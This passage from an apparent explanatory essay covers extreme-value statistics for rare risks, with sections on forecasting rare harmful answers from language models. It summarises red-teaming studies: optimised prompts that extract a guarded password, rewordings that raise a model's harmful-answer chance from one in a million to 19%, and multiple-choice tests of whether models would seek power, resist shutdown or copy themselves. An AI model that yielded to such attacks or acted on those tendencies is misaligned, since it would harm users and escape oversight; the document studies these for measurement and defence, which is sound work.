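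Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their argument about adoption as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of change to depend on "the speed of human and organizational change more than progress in capabilities". AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They also plan to track records through regular tests of "the upper bounds of AI capabilities" on long, messy tasks, partly as an early warning that AI might begin to automate AI research.

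Their account fits the fact that mathematics scores rose sharply without visible effects on GDP or employment. It fits crime less well, because criminals don't need regulatory approval or retrained staff. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike had by October counted three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the entire first half. The attackers used exploits that defenders already knew, but ran about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human. Attackers adopted AI quickly, but it changed ordinary attacks and required no record-breaking technique.

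### When the median misleads

A median can stay flat while the largest values grow. Suppose 100 companies suffer attacks in one year, 90 costing $100,000 each and ten costing $1 million each. The next year is the same, except that the ten most expensive attacks cost $10 million each. The median is $100,000 in both years, so an insurer that watched only the median would miss the rise in total losses from $19 million to $109 million.

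The same thing happens in a power law when the tail thickens. If the exponent a falls from 2 to 1, the median rises by less than 50%, but events more than 100 times the smallest value become 100 times as common.

Real losses can be just as lopsided. CrowdStrike describes a single group's theft of $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, equal to 3,650 ransom payments at Coveware's latest median. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for AI agents because violations are a "tail phenomenon". If an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, its median outcome is harmless.

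A median can also fall just because more small cases come to light. Suppose a regulator hears of five breaches costing $50,000, $100,000, $400,000, $800,000 and $2 million, with a median of $400,000. The next year the same five losses occur, but a new law also makes small firms report, which adds losses of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. The median falls by seven eighths to $50,000, although no loss became smaller and the total went up. The maximum and the number of losses above $300,000 are unchanged, so the record is the steadier guide here.

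Even without a change in reporting, one median can combine groups that are moving in opposite directions. For *The State of Ransomware 2026*, Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 technology leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks in the past year. The median ransom demand was $698,000, down from $1.3 million a year earlier. But in *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that in a separate Sophos study, the median demand nearly doubled to $2 million for large enterprises and fell for mid-sized organisations. A large company that relied on the overall median would have prepared for about a third of the demand it was likely to face, and would have thought that demands were falling.

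## The case for modelling the whole distribution

Suppose that one attack in 1,000 on a network exceeds 100 gigabits per second. The next year brings 10,000 attacks, and the largest reaches 400. If attack sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2, an unchanged distribution would produce a maximum at least that large 46% of the time. If the exponent is 4, it would do so only 4% of the time, and the network's owner should look for a new kind of attack. The two cases have the same record and the same number of attacks, and differ only in the tail of the distribution.

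People who model the whole distribution keep the largest values, which a median ignores. They conclude that a maximum is informative when interpreted alongside the number of attempts behind it and the shape of the distribution's tail. The attempts only need to be counted, but the shape of the tail has to be estimated, and hydrologists, insurers and engineers have long used two methods to do this.

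### Fitting the largest value in each period

The block-maxima method uses only the largest value in each period. An analyst cuts the data into blocks with about the same number of attempts, such as years of river levels or batches of 1,000 queries, and keeps the maximum of each block. The analyst then fits the generalised extreme value distribution, a single formula that covers all three families of tail. It gives the chance that a block's maximum stays below x as

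exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location of the maxima, σ sets their spread, and ξ (xi) sets the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and for a power law ξ equals 1/a. A negative ξ means the quantity has an upper limit. When ξ = 0, the tail is thin and the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)). A computer searches for the values of μ, σ and ξ that make the observed maxima most probable.

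The fitted formula also shows how far the maximum should rise with more attempts. If each block contains k times as many attempts and nothing else changes, ξ stays the same and μ rises by σ(k^ξ − 1)/ξ, or by σ ln k when ξ = 0. In a thin-tailed series with ξ = 0, μ = 100 and σ = 10, ten times as many attempts would raise μ to about 123, so a new record of 125 would not indicate drift.

The method wastes data. Cloudflare counted 1,186 attacks above one terabit per second in the first three quarters of 2026. A fit to quarterly maxima would use only three of them, too few to estimate three parameters.

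### Fitting every value above a threshold

The threshold method keeps all the large values. The analyst chooses a high threshold u, notes the share of attempts that exceeded it (ζ, or zeta), and subtracts u from each value above it to get the excesses. For most distributions that statisticians work with, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an excess is larger than y is

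(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is the same as in the block-maxima formula, but σ now sets the scale of the excesses. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

A threshold that is too low includes ordinary values that follow a different curve, and one that is too high leaves too few values to fit. Analysts usually repeat the fit at several thresholds and look for a range over which ξ hardly changes.

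They often report the result as a return level, the size that one attempt in N exceeds on average. A single attempt exceeds x with probability ζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ) × ((Nζ)^ξ − 1),

or u + σ ln(Nζ) when ξ = 0.

Suppose an insurer has records of 10,000 incidents, of which 200 cost more than $1 million, so ζ = 0.02. The fit gives σ = $0.5 million and ξ = 0.5, so σ/ξ is $1 million. For the one-in-10,000 loss, Nζ is 200 and its square root is 14.1, so the return level is 1 + 1 × (14.1 − 1), or $14.1 million. For the one-in-a-million loss, Nζ is 20,000 and the return level is $141 million.

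The chance that at least one of N independent attempts exceeds the N-attempt return level is about 63%, so a return level is not a worst case.

The answer is also very sensitive to ξ. With 200 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√200, or 0.11, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The table shows the return levels at both ends of that interval, with σ fixed at $0.5 million, and adds the thin-tailed case for comparison.

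| Shape ξ | One-in-10,000 loss | One-in-a-million loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.6 million | $6.0 million |
| 0.3 | $7.5 million | $32 million |
| 0.5 | $14.1 million | $141 million |
| 0.7 | $29 million | $732 million |

Between ξ = 0.3 and ξ = 0.7, the one-in-10,000 loss varies by a factor of four and the one-in-a-million loss by a factor of 23. The true ranges are somewhat narrower, because a fit that overestimates ξ tends to underestimate σ. Even so, the insurer can estimate the one-in-10,000 loss, which its records could contain, far more precisely than a loss a hundred times rarer.

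### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries without getting a harmful answer may want to know whether any of the next 100,000 will produce one. The failure count doesn't help, because it is zero, so Jones and colleagues measure how close each query came to failure and then apply a version of the threshold method.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A single trial will almost certainly fail to distinguish it from a query whose probability is a thousand times lower, because both will look safe.

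The next step converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). One in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53, 50% becomes 0.37 and 90% becomes 2.25. Unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, these scores have no upper limit, so a straight line through them can continue indefinitely without predicting an impossible probability.

The researchers then rank the queries by score. In a test of 1,000, roughly one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, two in 1,000 as high as the runner-up, and so on. They take the natural logarithm of this share, S, for the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

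ln S = c − dψ.

A straight line on this plot means an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the generalised Pareto distribution. The method therefore assumes the shape of the tail and estimates only its position and scale. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast for the highest score among n queries, ψ = (c + ln n)/d, which converts back into a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In an invented example, the line puts the one-in-100 query at p = 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query at p = 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, and it does so again with every tenfold rise in queries. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. So if the worst query in a test failed once in 10,000 tries, the forecast would be that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

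Extreme-value theory gives some support for a straight line, because it allows only three kinds of tail and this is one of them. Jones and colleagues also argue by analogy. They point out that a language model's errors fall along a power law as developers train it with more computing power. Trying more queries is a kind of search, like training, so they expect the worst query to follow a similar law.

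### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The tests covered two Anthropic models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They compared the tail fit with a log-normal fit, which extrapolates from a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

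The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit did better than the log-normal fit, although it used only ten scores. When the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the tail fit's average error on the share of queries fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76, while the log-normal fit's rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Most of the added queries were ordinary, and they presumably made the log-normal curve fit better in the middle but worse in the tail. This is evidence against judging extremes from typical cases, even with plenty of data.

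An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The tail fit was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. This difference matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of that answer. For a more realistic check, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained useful information. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The error was 0.47 when the forecast was just the highest probability seen in the test, which is what someone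 who watched only the record would use. These forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, so they were shorter extrapolations than those in the table.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere when answering multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. But a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do in a real task.

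Another test applied the forecasts to a tester's choice, on a fixed budget, between using a cheap model to write many attacking queries and using a better model to write fewer. The forecasts identified the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

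The forecasts covered up to about three orders of magnitude more queries than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking this would require generating the billion queries.

### Where the straight line fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts. They took 85,601 English prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 44 prompts at a time, fewer than half as many as in Jones and colleagues' smallest test. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true probability in the median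 trial was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

Some of the error would remain even if the tail were straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but it is sometimes far rarer, and its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too steeply, and forecasts from ten points are too high on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

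Real tails also curve away from the line, so the forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts of reply length and rated toxicity were too high, apparently because those scores approach a ceiling that the test prompts don't reach.

The worst forecasting errors occur when a test lacks a kind of input that appears in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a type that reliably makes a model misbehave. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The highest test scores then come from other types of prompt, so fitting a better curve to them would not predict the misbehaviour.

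Schwarzer and Niekum instructed a small model never to reveal a password and gave it prompts that tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, but a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecasts made from the test set were typically off by a factor of nearly 60. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest type and the deployment prompts from the others, the typical error rose to a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

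Checking that test queries resemble real ones overall does not rule this out. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily close by standard measures of similarity and still have very different extremes in a large enough deployment.

Their remedy is to change the model through extra training that penalises errors in the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. An earlier attempt on those prompts had seemed to do better, improving the forecast in all 12 runs, but the models the researchers checked answered most ordinary questions with asterisks.

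### Measuring rare answers directly

Developers extrapolate partly because rare answers take many tries to observe. If an answer appears once in 10,000 tries on average, there is a 95% chance that it won't appear in 500 tries. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describe more efficient ways to measure such probabilities.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give those answers, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and about 500 were enough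 to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

The technique can measure the chance that a model gives any harmful answer, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly had to use the chance of one specific wording in their forecasts. However, it requires access to the model's internal parameters and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had a model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the chance was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate based on a single wording can therefore be badly wrong for the same request as people will phrase it.

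Estimates based on many wordings were more useful. The researchers put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings into a test set and used it to predict the worst case in the rest, with good results. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" ones were probably variants of requests in the test set. The prediction also covered only a little over twice as many rewordings as the test set.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods that physicists use to simulate rare events. They oversample texts with extreme values of a chosen property, then correct for the oversampling. With 8 million generated texts, they could study properties that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion texts. With plain sampling, they would need over ten million times as many texts to expect one example. According to Angell and colleagues, however,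 the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they don't show how well the approach would work for harmful behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different objection, which is that methods of this kind deliberately produce many failures, and severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This matters little for a model that only writes text in a closed experiment, but much more for one that can act on real systems. Extrapolation avoids the danger but gives a less certain answer.

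### Assumptions that can break

The formulas treat every attempt as an independent draw, but real attacks often come in campaigns, where one group uses the same tools against many targets. Suppose the insurer's 200 large losses came from 40 campaigns, each of which caused five similar losses. The insurer then has about 40 independent observations, and the 95% interval for ξ widens from 0.3–0.7 to roughly 0–1. Analysts often deal with this by keeping only the largest value from each cluster, which gives intervals that better reflect the uncertainty but leaves less data.

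Extrapolating from a fitted tail also requires conditions to stay the same. A tail fitted to Cloudflare's figures for the first quarter of 2026 would have predicted only a small part of the sixfold rise in giant attacks in the second quarter. An analyst can let σ or μ change over time, but must then also estimate the trend from the same few large values. For language models, a new version or a new safety filter can change the tail suddenly.

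Even in stable conditions, a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of the share of risky queries over many random test sets, the error fell from 0.8 orders of magnitude to 0.4. A developer with a single test set cannot average this way and would have to test more queries to get a similar benefit.

The test inputs must also resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't cover a change in what people ask. The researchers suggest building tests from past usage or from a small trial release, which should work best for products whose users change slowly.

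An attacker who adapts violates several of these assumptions. Each new query depends on how the model answered the last one, so the attempts are not independent. The attacker searches for inputs that work, so the inputs soon stop resembling the test set. When the developer blocks one approach, the attacker moves to another, so conditions change. The number of attempts is a poor guide to risk when each attempt can be much better than the last. Someone who repeated the original request to Phi-4 a thousand times would have about a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, while someone who had found the worst rewording would need about five tries on average.

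Testers can search for such inputs, but Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss failures that an attacker would find, or turn up ones too rare to matter. They also suggest repeating the forecast after release, using real queries as they arrive. The test data would then include new kinds of prompt soon after users began sending them, though a developer would still not learn of a sudden new attack until it had started.

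## Whether a new record shows change or only more attempts

Fitting the tail of a distribution takes dozens of large values, and for many series only the records are public. A list of dated records is still useful, because chance alone produces records at a predictable rate. If records arrive much faster than that, either the values themselves have changed or only the number of attempts has, and the list often can't show which.

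### How often records fall when nothing changes

Suppose a weather station notes the temperature every 1 July and the climate is stable. After ten years, each of the ten readings is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest is a record with probability 1/10. In general, the nth value is a record with probability 1/n. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that this holds for thin and heavy tails alike, since only the order of the values matters, as long as they are independent and come from the same distribution.

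Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records. For 100 values, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 5.2. For 1,000 values it is 7.5, and for a million only 14.4. The actual number varies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for 100 values, so eight records in a series of 100 would be weak evidence of change.

A long-standing record is also weak evidence that progress has stopped. In a stable series, the highest of the first ten values has a 50% chance of still being the record after 20 values and a 10% chance after 100. Krug shows that the average wait for the next record is infinite because the rare long waits are so long.

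### More attempts or better attempts

Krug reviews two explanations for records that arrive faster than this. Yang proposed the first in 1975 to account for the frequency of Olympic records. In Yang's model the distribution of results never changes, but more people compete each time. Every attempt so far is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best came in the latest period is that period's share of all attempts. If four successive periods have 1, 2, 4 and 8 attempts, the fourth sets a record with probability 8/15, or 53%. When attempts grow by a factor g each period, the latest period's share tends to (g − 1)/g, which is one half if attempts double.

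Ballerini and Resnick studied the second explanation, in which each period has one attempt but the whole distribution shifts upwards by an amount c each period, as it might if athletes trained better. The record rate again settles above zero, but its level now depends on the distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with scale b (standard deviation about 1.28b), the rate tends to 1 − exp(−c/b).

The two limits are equal when c = b ln g. Doubling the number of attempts each period therefore gives the same record rate, one half, as a drift of 0.69b, or about half a standard deviation.

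The match holds for every n, not only in the long run. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) derives the exact probability that the nth value is a record when Gumbel values with scale b drift by c per step. It is (1 − e^(−c/b))/(1 − e^(−nc/b)), and replacing e^(c/b) with g gives Yang's formula.

Under the block-maxima rule for thin tails, making N times as many attempts shifts a Gumbel curve up by b ln N without changing its shape. Doubling the attempts therefore raises each period's best result exactly as much as a drift of b ln 2 would. The records match in both size and date, so no analysis of the best results alone can tell more attempts from drift, however long the series.

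The table gives the expected number of records after 10, 20 and 100 periods.

| Periods | No change | Attempts grow 8% a period, or drift of 0.077b | Attempts double each period, or drift of 0.69b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 50.8 |

Counting records can rule out a constant number of attempts quite quickly when attempts double, but telling 8% growth from no growth would take a very long series.

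A similar equivalence holds for heavy-tailed series, but in percentage terms. Under a power law with exponent a, multiplying the number of attempts by g has nearly the same effect on the maximum as multiplying every value by g^(1/a). With a = 2, doubling the attempts affects the maximum about as much as raising every value by 41%. Adding a fixed amount to the values each period has much less effect, and Franke and colleagues show that if a is below 1, this drift eventually makes no difference to the record rate.

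The 8% column is based on the Olympics, where Yang estimated that the population supplying the athletes grew by about 8% between one Games and the next. In the long run, that growth alone would produce a record in a given event at about one Games in 13 or 14. At the twentieth Games the chance would be 9.4%, compared with 5% for a constant population. Olympic records fell much more often than this, and Yang concluded that population growth could not explain them. However, the number of people who train seriously for a sport can grow faster than the population, so the extra records could reflect a larger rise in attempts, better athletes, or both.

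### Data that can separate the explanations

A count of attempts is the most direct evidence. If the number of attempts has stayed level while records keep being broken, the distribution must have changed. If attempts have doubled every period, half the periods should include a new record even if the distribution has stayed the same.

Another test is whether the median of all attempts has moved. More attempts from the same distribution leave it unchanged, while a drift of 0.69b moves it by more than five standard deviations in ten periods. The test can fail if many newcomers are beginners, because they pull the median down. An analyst with access to every result can also draw the same number of attempts at random from each period and compare the best of each sample. This removes the effect of a growing number of attempts, but not the effect of a change in who takes part.

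Krug adds a third explanation, in which the spread of the values grows. If nothing changed, the hundredth value would have a 1% chance of being a record. If the spread grows in proportion to time, the chance is about 3% for a power law with a = 2, 5% for an exponential tail and 12% for a bounded quantity whose values are all equally likely. Widening raises the chance least for heavy tails. In all three cases the record rate still falls towards zero, unlike the rate under steady drift or exponentially growing attempts.

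If a distribution widens around a fixed centre, its median stays the same, as it does when only the number of attempts grows. Detecting the widening requires a measure of spread, such as the distance from the median to the 90th percentile. In AI, the spread would widen if a few developers pulled ahead while the rest made no progress.

Climate researchers can test all three explanations because they have every reading, and each calendar day supplies one reading a year. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, found that monthly averages at American weather stations rose by 0.018°C a year from 1960 to 2010. The standard deviation stayed at about 1.9°C, with no significant trend. Since the number of attempts was fixed and the spread was steady, only drift could explain the extra heat records.

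The drift was only a hundredth of a standard deviation a year. By Wergen and colleagues' approximation, that raises the chance of a record in the fiftieth year from 2% to about 3%. This change is too small to detect in a single series, but they had the equivalent of 700 to 900 independent series. In European daily data for 1976–2005, an average station set 17 heat records in a year, and earlier work by Wergen and Krug attributed five of them to warming. The other 12 are about what chance would produce, since each of 365 calendar days has a one in 30 chance of a record in the thirtieth year.

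AI researchers rarely have such data. They often don't know how many models a developer tried before publishing a score, and a count of AI incidents depends on how many people report them.

### Compute in the largest training runs

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is one of the few AI measures with data on records, typical values and counts of attempts. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold increase. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* notes that OpenAI selected well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", so its data were close to a series of records.

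Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found a doubling time of 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. That is growth of 4.3 times a year, compared with 11.5 times for OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months.

Sevilla and colleagues' estimate differs from OpenAI's because their data cover more years and they treat the largest systems as a separate group. OpenAI's choice of the largest systems doesn't explain the gap. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own broader sample to roughly OpenAI's period, the 31 systems from September 2012 to December 2017 gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2.

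Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or large companies started a second trend in late 2015 with systems 10 to 100 times bigger than usual. In the second case, OpenAI's line would have climbed steeply because it ran from ordinary systems to giant ones. They prefer the second interpretation but are not confident that the ordinary and giant systems are distinct groups.

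They estimate a doubling time of 3.7 months before December 2017 and 4.5 months afterwards, but 5.7 months over the whole decade, which is longer than in either part. This is possible because the line fitted to the later systems starts about 20 times lower than the earlier line ends. Some systems of 2017 were exceptionally large for their time, especially AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go.

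OpenAI's compute trend stopped holding almost as soon as the company published it. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest run had less than doubled in almost three years. At the earlier rate, it would have doubled about ten times, a thousandfold rise.

Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting systems, because outliers tend to dominate those trends. An early outlier pulls up the start of the line and stops later systems from counting as records. Suppose compute doubles every year for ten years, with one model a year, but the second year also has a model 16 times above the trend. No model sets a record in years three to six. A line through the record-setters gives a doubling time of 15.7 months, compared with 13.9 for a line through all 11 models and a true figure of 12.

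The two AlphaGo systems had this effect on the real data. When Sevilla and colleagues exclude them, they count nine record-setters from 2016 to 2022, with a doubling time of 7.5 months. Including them reduces the count to seven and lengthens the doubling time to 8.5 months (interval 2.3 to 19.3), although the paper's text says a year. An outlier near the end of a series makes growth look faster instead, and the AlphaGo systems were near the end when OpenAI drew its trend line.

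Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reduces the problem by using every model that ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. One very large model fills only one of the ten places, so other large models still count. The growth rate stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year for cut-offs from the top five to the top 20. Even so, when Epoch AI looked for a change in the trend, it found that the AlphaGo systems "single-handedly warp" the result.

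| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known large systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable systems | 2012–2017 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable systems | 2012–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
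| Epoch AI | Top ten, with the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten, without them | 2018–2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Top five language models | 2020–2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

The slower rates have also given more accurate predictions. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10^23 operations. At four to five times a year, growth from there would put the largest model of March 2023 at between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10^25. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 3 × 10^26, which is 15 times that estimate.

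The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth per year and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

More attempts explain very little of this growth. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the number of notable models with compute estimates grew by 18% a year from 2010, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run grew by 11%. By Yang's formula, 18% growth alone would eventually produce a record in only about 15% of years. Under a power law with tail exponent a, that growth would multiply the largest run by 1.18^(1/a) each year. For this factor to equal 5, a would have to be about 0.1, a tail so heavy that runs above ten times any given size would be only about a fifth rarer than runs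 above that size.

The middle of the distribution also moved. Compute in notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 5.3 in the top ten, so most of the rise at the frontier is drift. The remaining difference is small enough that extra attempts or a widening spread could explain it. Since 2018, compute in the top ten, excluding the AlphaGo systems, has grown at about the same rate as in notable models. However, models can be classed as notable for their cost or performance, so compute in the typical AI model may have grown more slowly.

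Some recent estimates of training compute may be too high. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this total includes the later stages of training. If outside estimates were always too high by the same factor, the growth rate calculated from them would still be right, but an error that grew over time would exaggerate it. Kaplan's figures also mean that a model can set a capability record with less than a fifth of the compute of the largest known run, so a compute record is an unreliable sign of a capability record.

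### Predicting the size of the next record

Speedrunners compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible, and their websites keep long, well-dated lists of records. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 of these records in 25 categories. If players made attempts at a constant rate and nothing else changed, each gap between records would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The actual gaps stayed level or lengthened slowly, so the rate of attempts or something else must have changed.

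Erdil and Sevilla don't try to establish whether players made more attempts or played better. They point out that anyone who can freely choose both the tail of the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records. Instead, they predict how large each improvement will be. If R_t is the tth record time, their model is

ln(R_t/R_(t+1)) = A × t^β × a random factor.

When the cut in the record is small, the left-hand side is close to the percentage cut. A negative β means that successive improvements shrink. Over the first 50 records β averaged −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about an eighth the size of the first. Each category has its own A and β, but the model treats these as draws from bell curves shared by all categories, so the estimates for a game with few records also use data from the others.

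Erdil and Sevilla applied a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, using 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They converted each error rate p to ln(p/(1 − p)), because improvements on that scale need not shrink as the error approaches zero. Here β was −0.57, so the tenth improvement was typically about a quarter the size of the first.

They compared the forecasts with a rule that always predicts no improvement.

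| Forecast | How errors count | No-change rule | Model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later speedrunning records, from the first ten | Average size | 0.77% | 0.59% | 23% |
| Later speedrunning records, from the first ten | Extra weight on large errors | 3.33% | 3.20% | 4% |
| Latest record on 254 benchmarks | Average size | 16.9% | 10.6% | 37% |
| Latest record on 254 benchmarks | Extra weight on large errors | 24.0% | 16.9% | 30% |
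| Speedrunning record eight weeks ahead | Extra weight on large errors | 3.99% | 3.17% | 21% |

The no-change rule is a weak baseline in the first four rows. Those tests score forecasts of the size of the next improvement when one is certain to occur, so a forecast of zero is always wrong. On the speedrunning records, a moving average of recent improvements did about as well as the model, with no statistically significant difference between them.

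The eight-week test is fairer because the record may not be broken in that time, so the forecaster also has to predict when it will be. A version of the model cut the error by a fifth. Erdil and Sevilla did not run this test on machine-learning benchmarks, so their results are better evidence of the size of benchmark records than of their timing.

A few very large jumps account for most of the error in the second row, and none of the methods predicted them. But the model implies that about one in 50 benchmark improvements will be ten times as large as recent ones, so a single large jump in a score is not enough to show that the trend has changed.

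The sizes of the improvements don't reveal their cause either. Erdil and Sevilla show that repeated draws from one fixed distribution would produce β = −1 if the logarithms of the times followed a Gumbel distribution, and the speedrunning figure of −0.93 is close to that. Players who never got better could have produced much the same pattern of shrinking improvements, at the same steady pace, if the number of attempts had grown exponentially.

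## How much luck inflates a top benchmark score

A benchmark score estimates how well a model would do on all tasks of the same kind, whereas a speedrunner's time is an exact record of one run. A model that could solve 78% of all such tasks might easily score 76% or 80% on a test of 500, depending on which tasks it contains. The top-ranked model probably got there partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its ability. This is called the selection bias of the maximum, or the winner's curse.

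### The best score and the best system

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023, last revised September 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "state of the art". One is the highest score anyone obtained on a particular test, and the other is the average score the best system would get on new tests of the same kind. The first tends to be higher even when every score is an unbiased estimate.

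In their example, entrants predict 20 flips of a fair coin, so nobody's true accuracy is above 50%. Of the 2^20 possible patterns of right and wrong guesses, 211 have at least 18 right, so a single guesser has a 0.0002 chance of scoring that high. Among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000, or 18%. The organisers could then report 90% accuracy for an entrant who would, on average, get only ten of the next 20 flips right.

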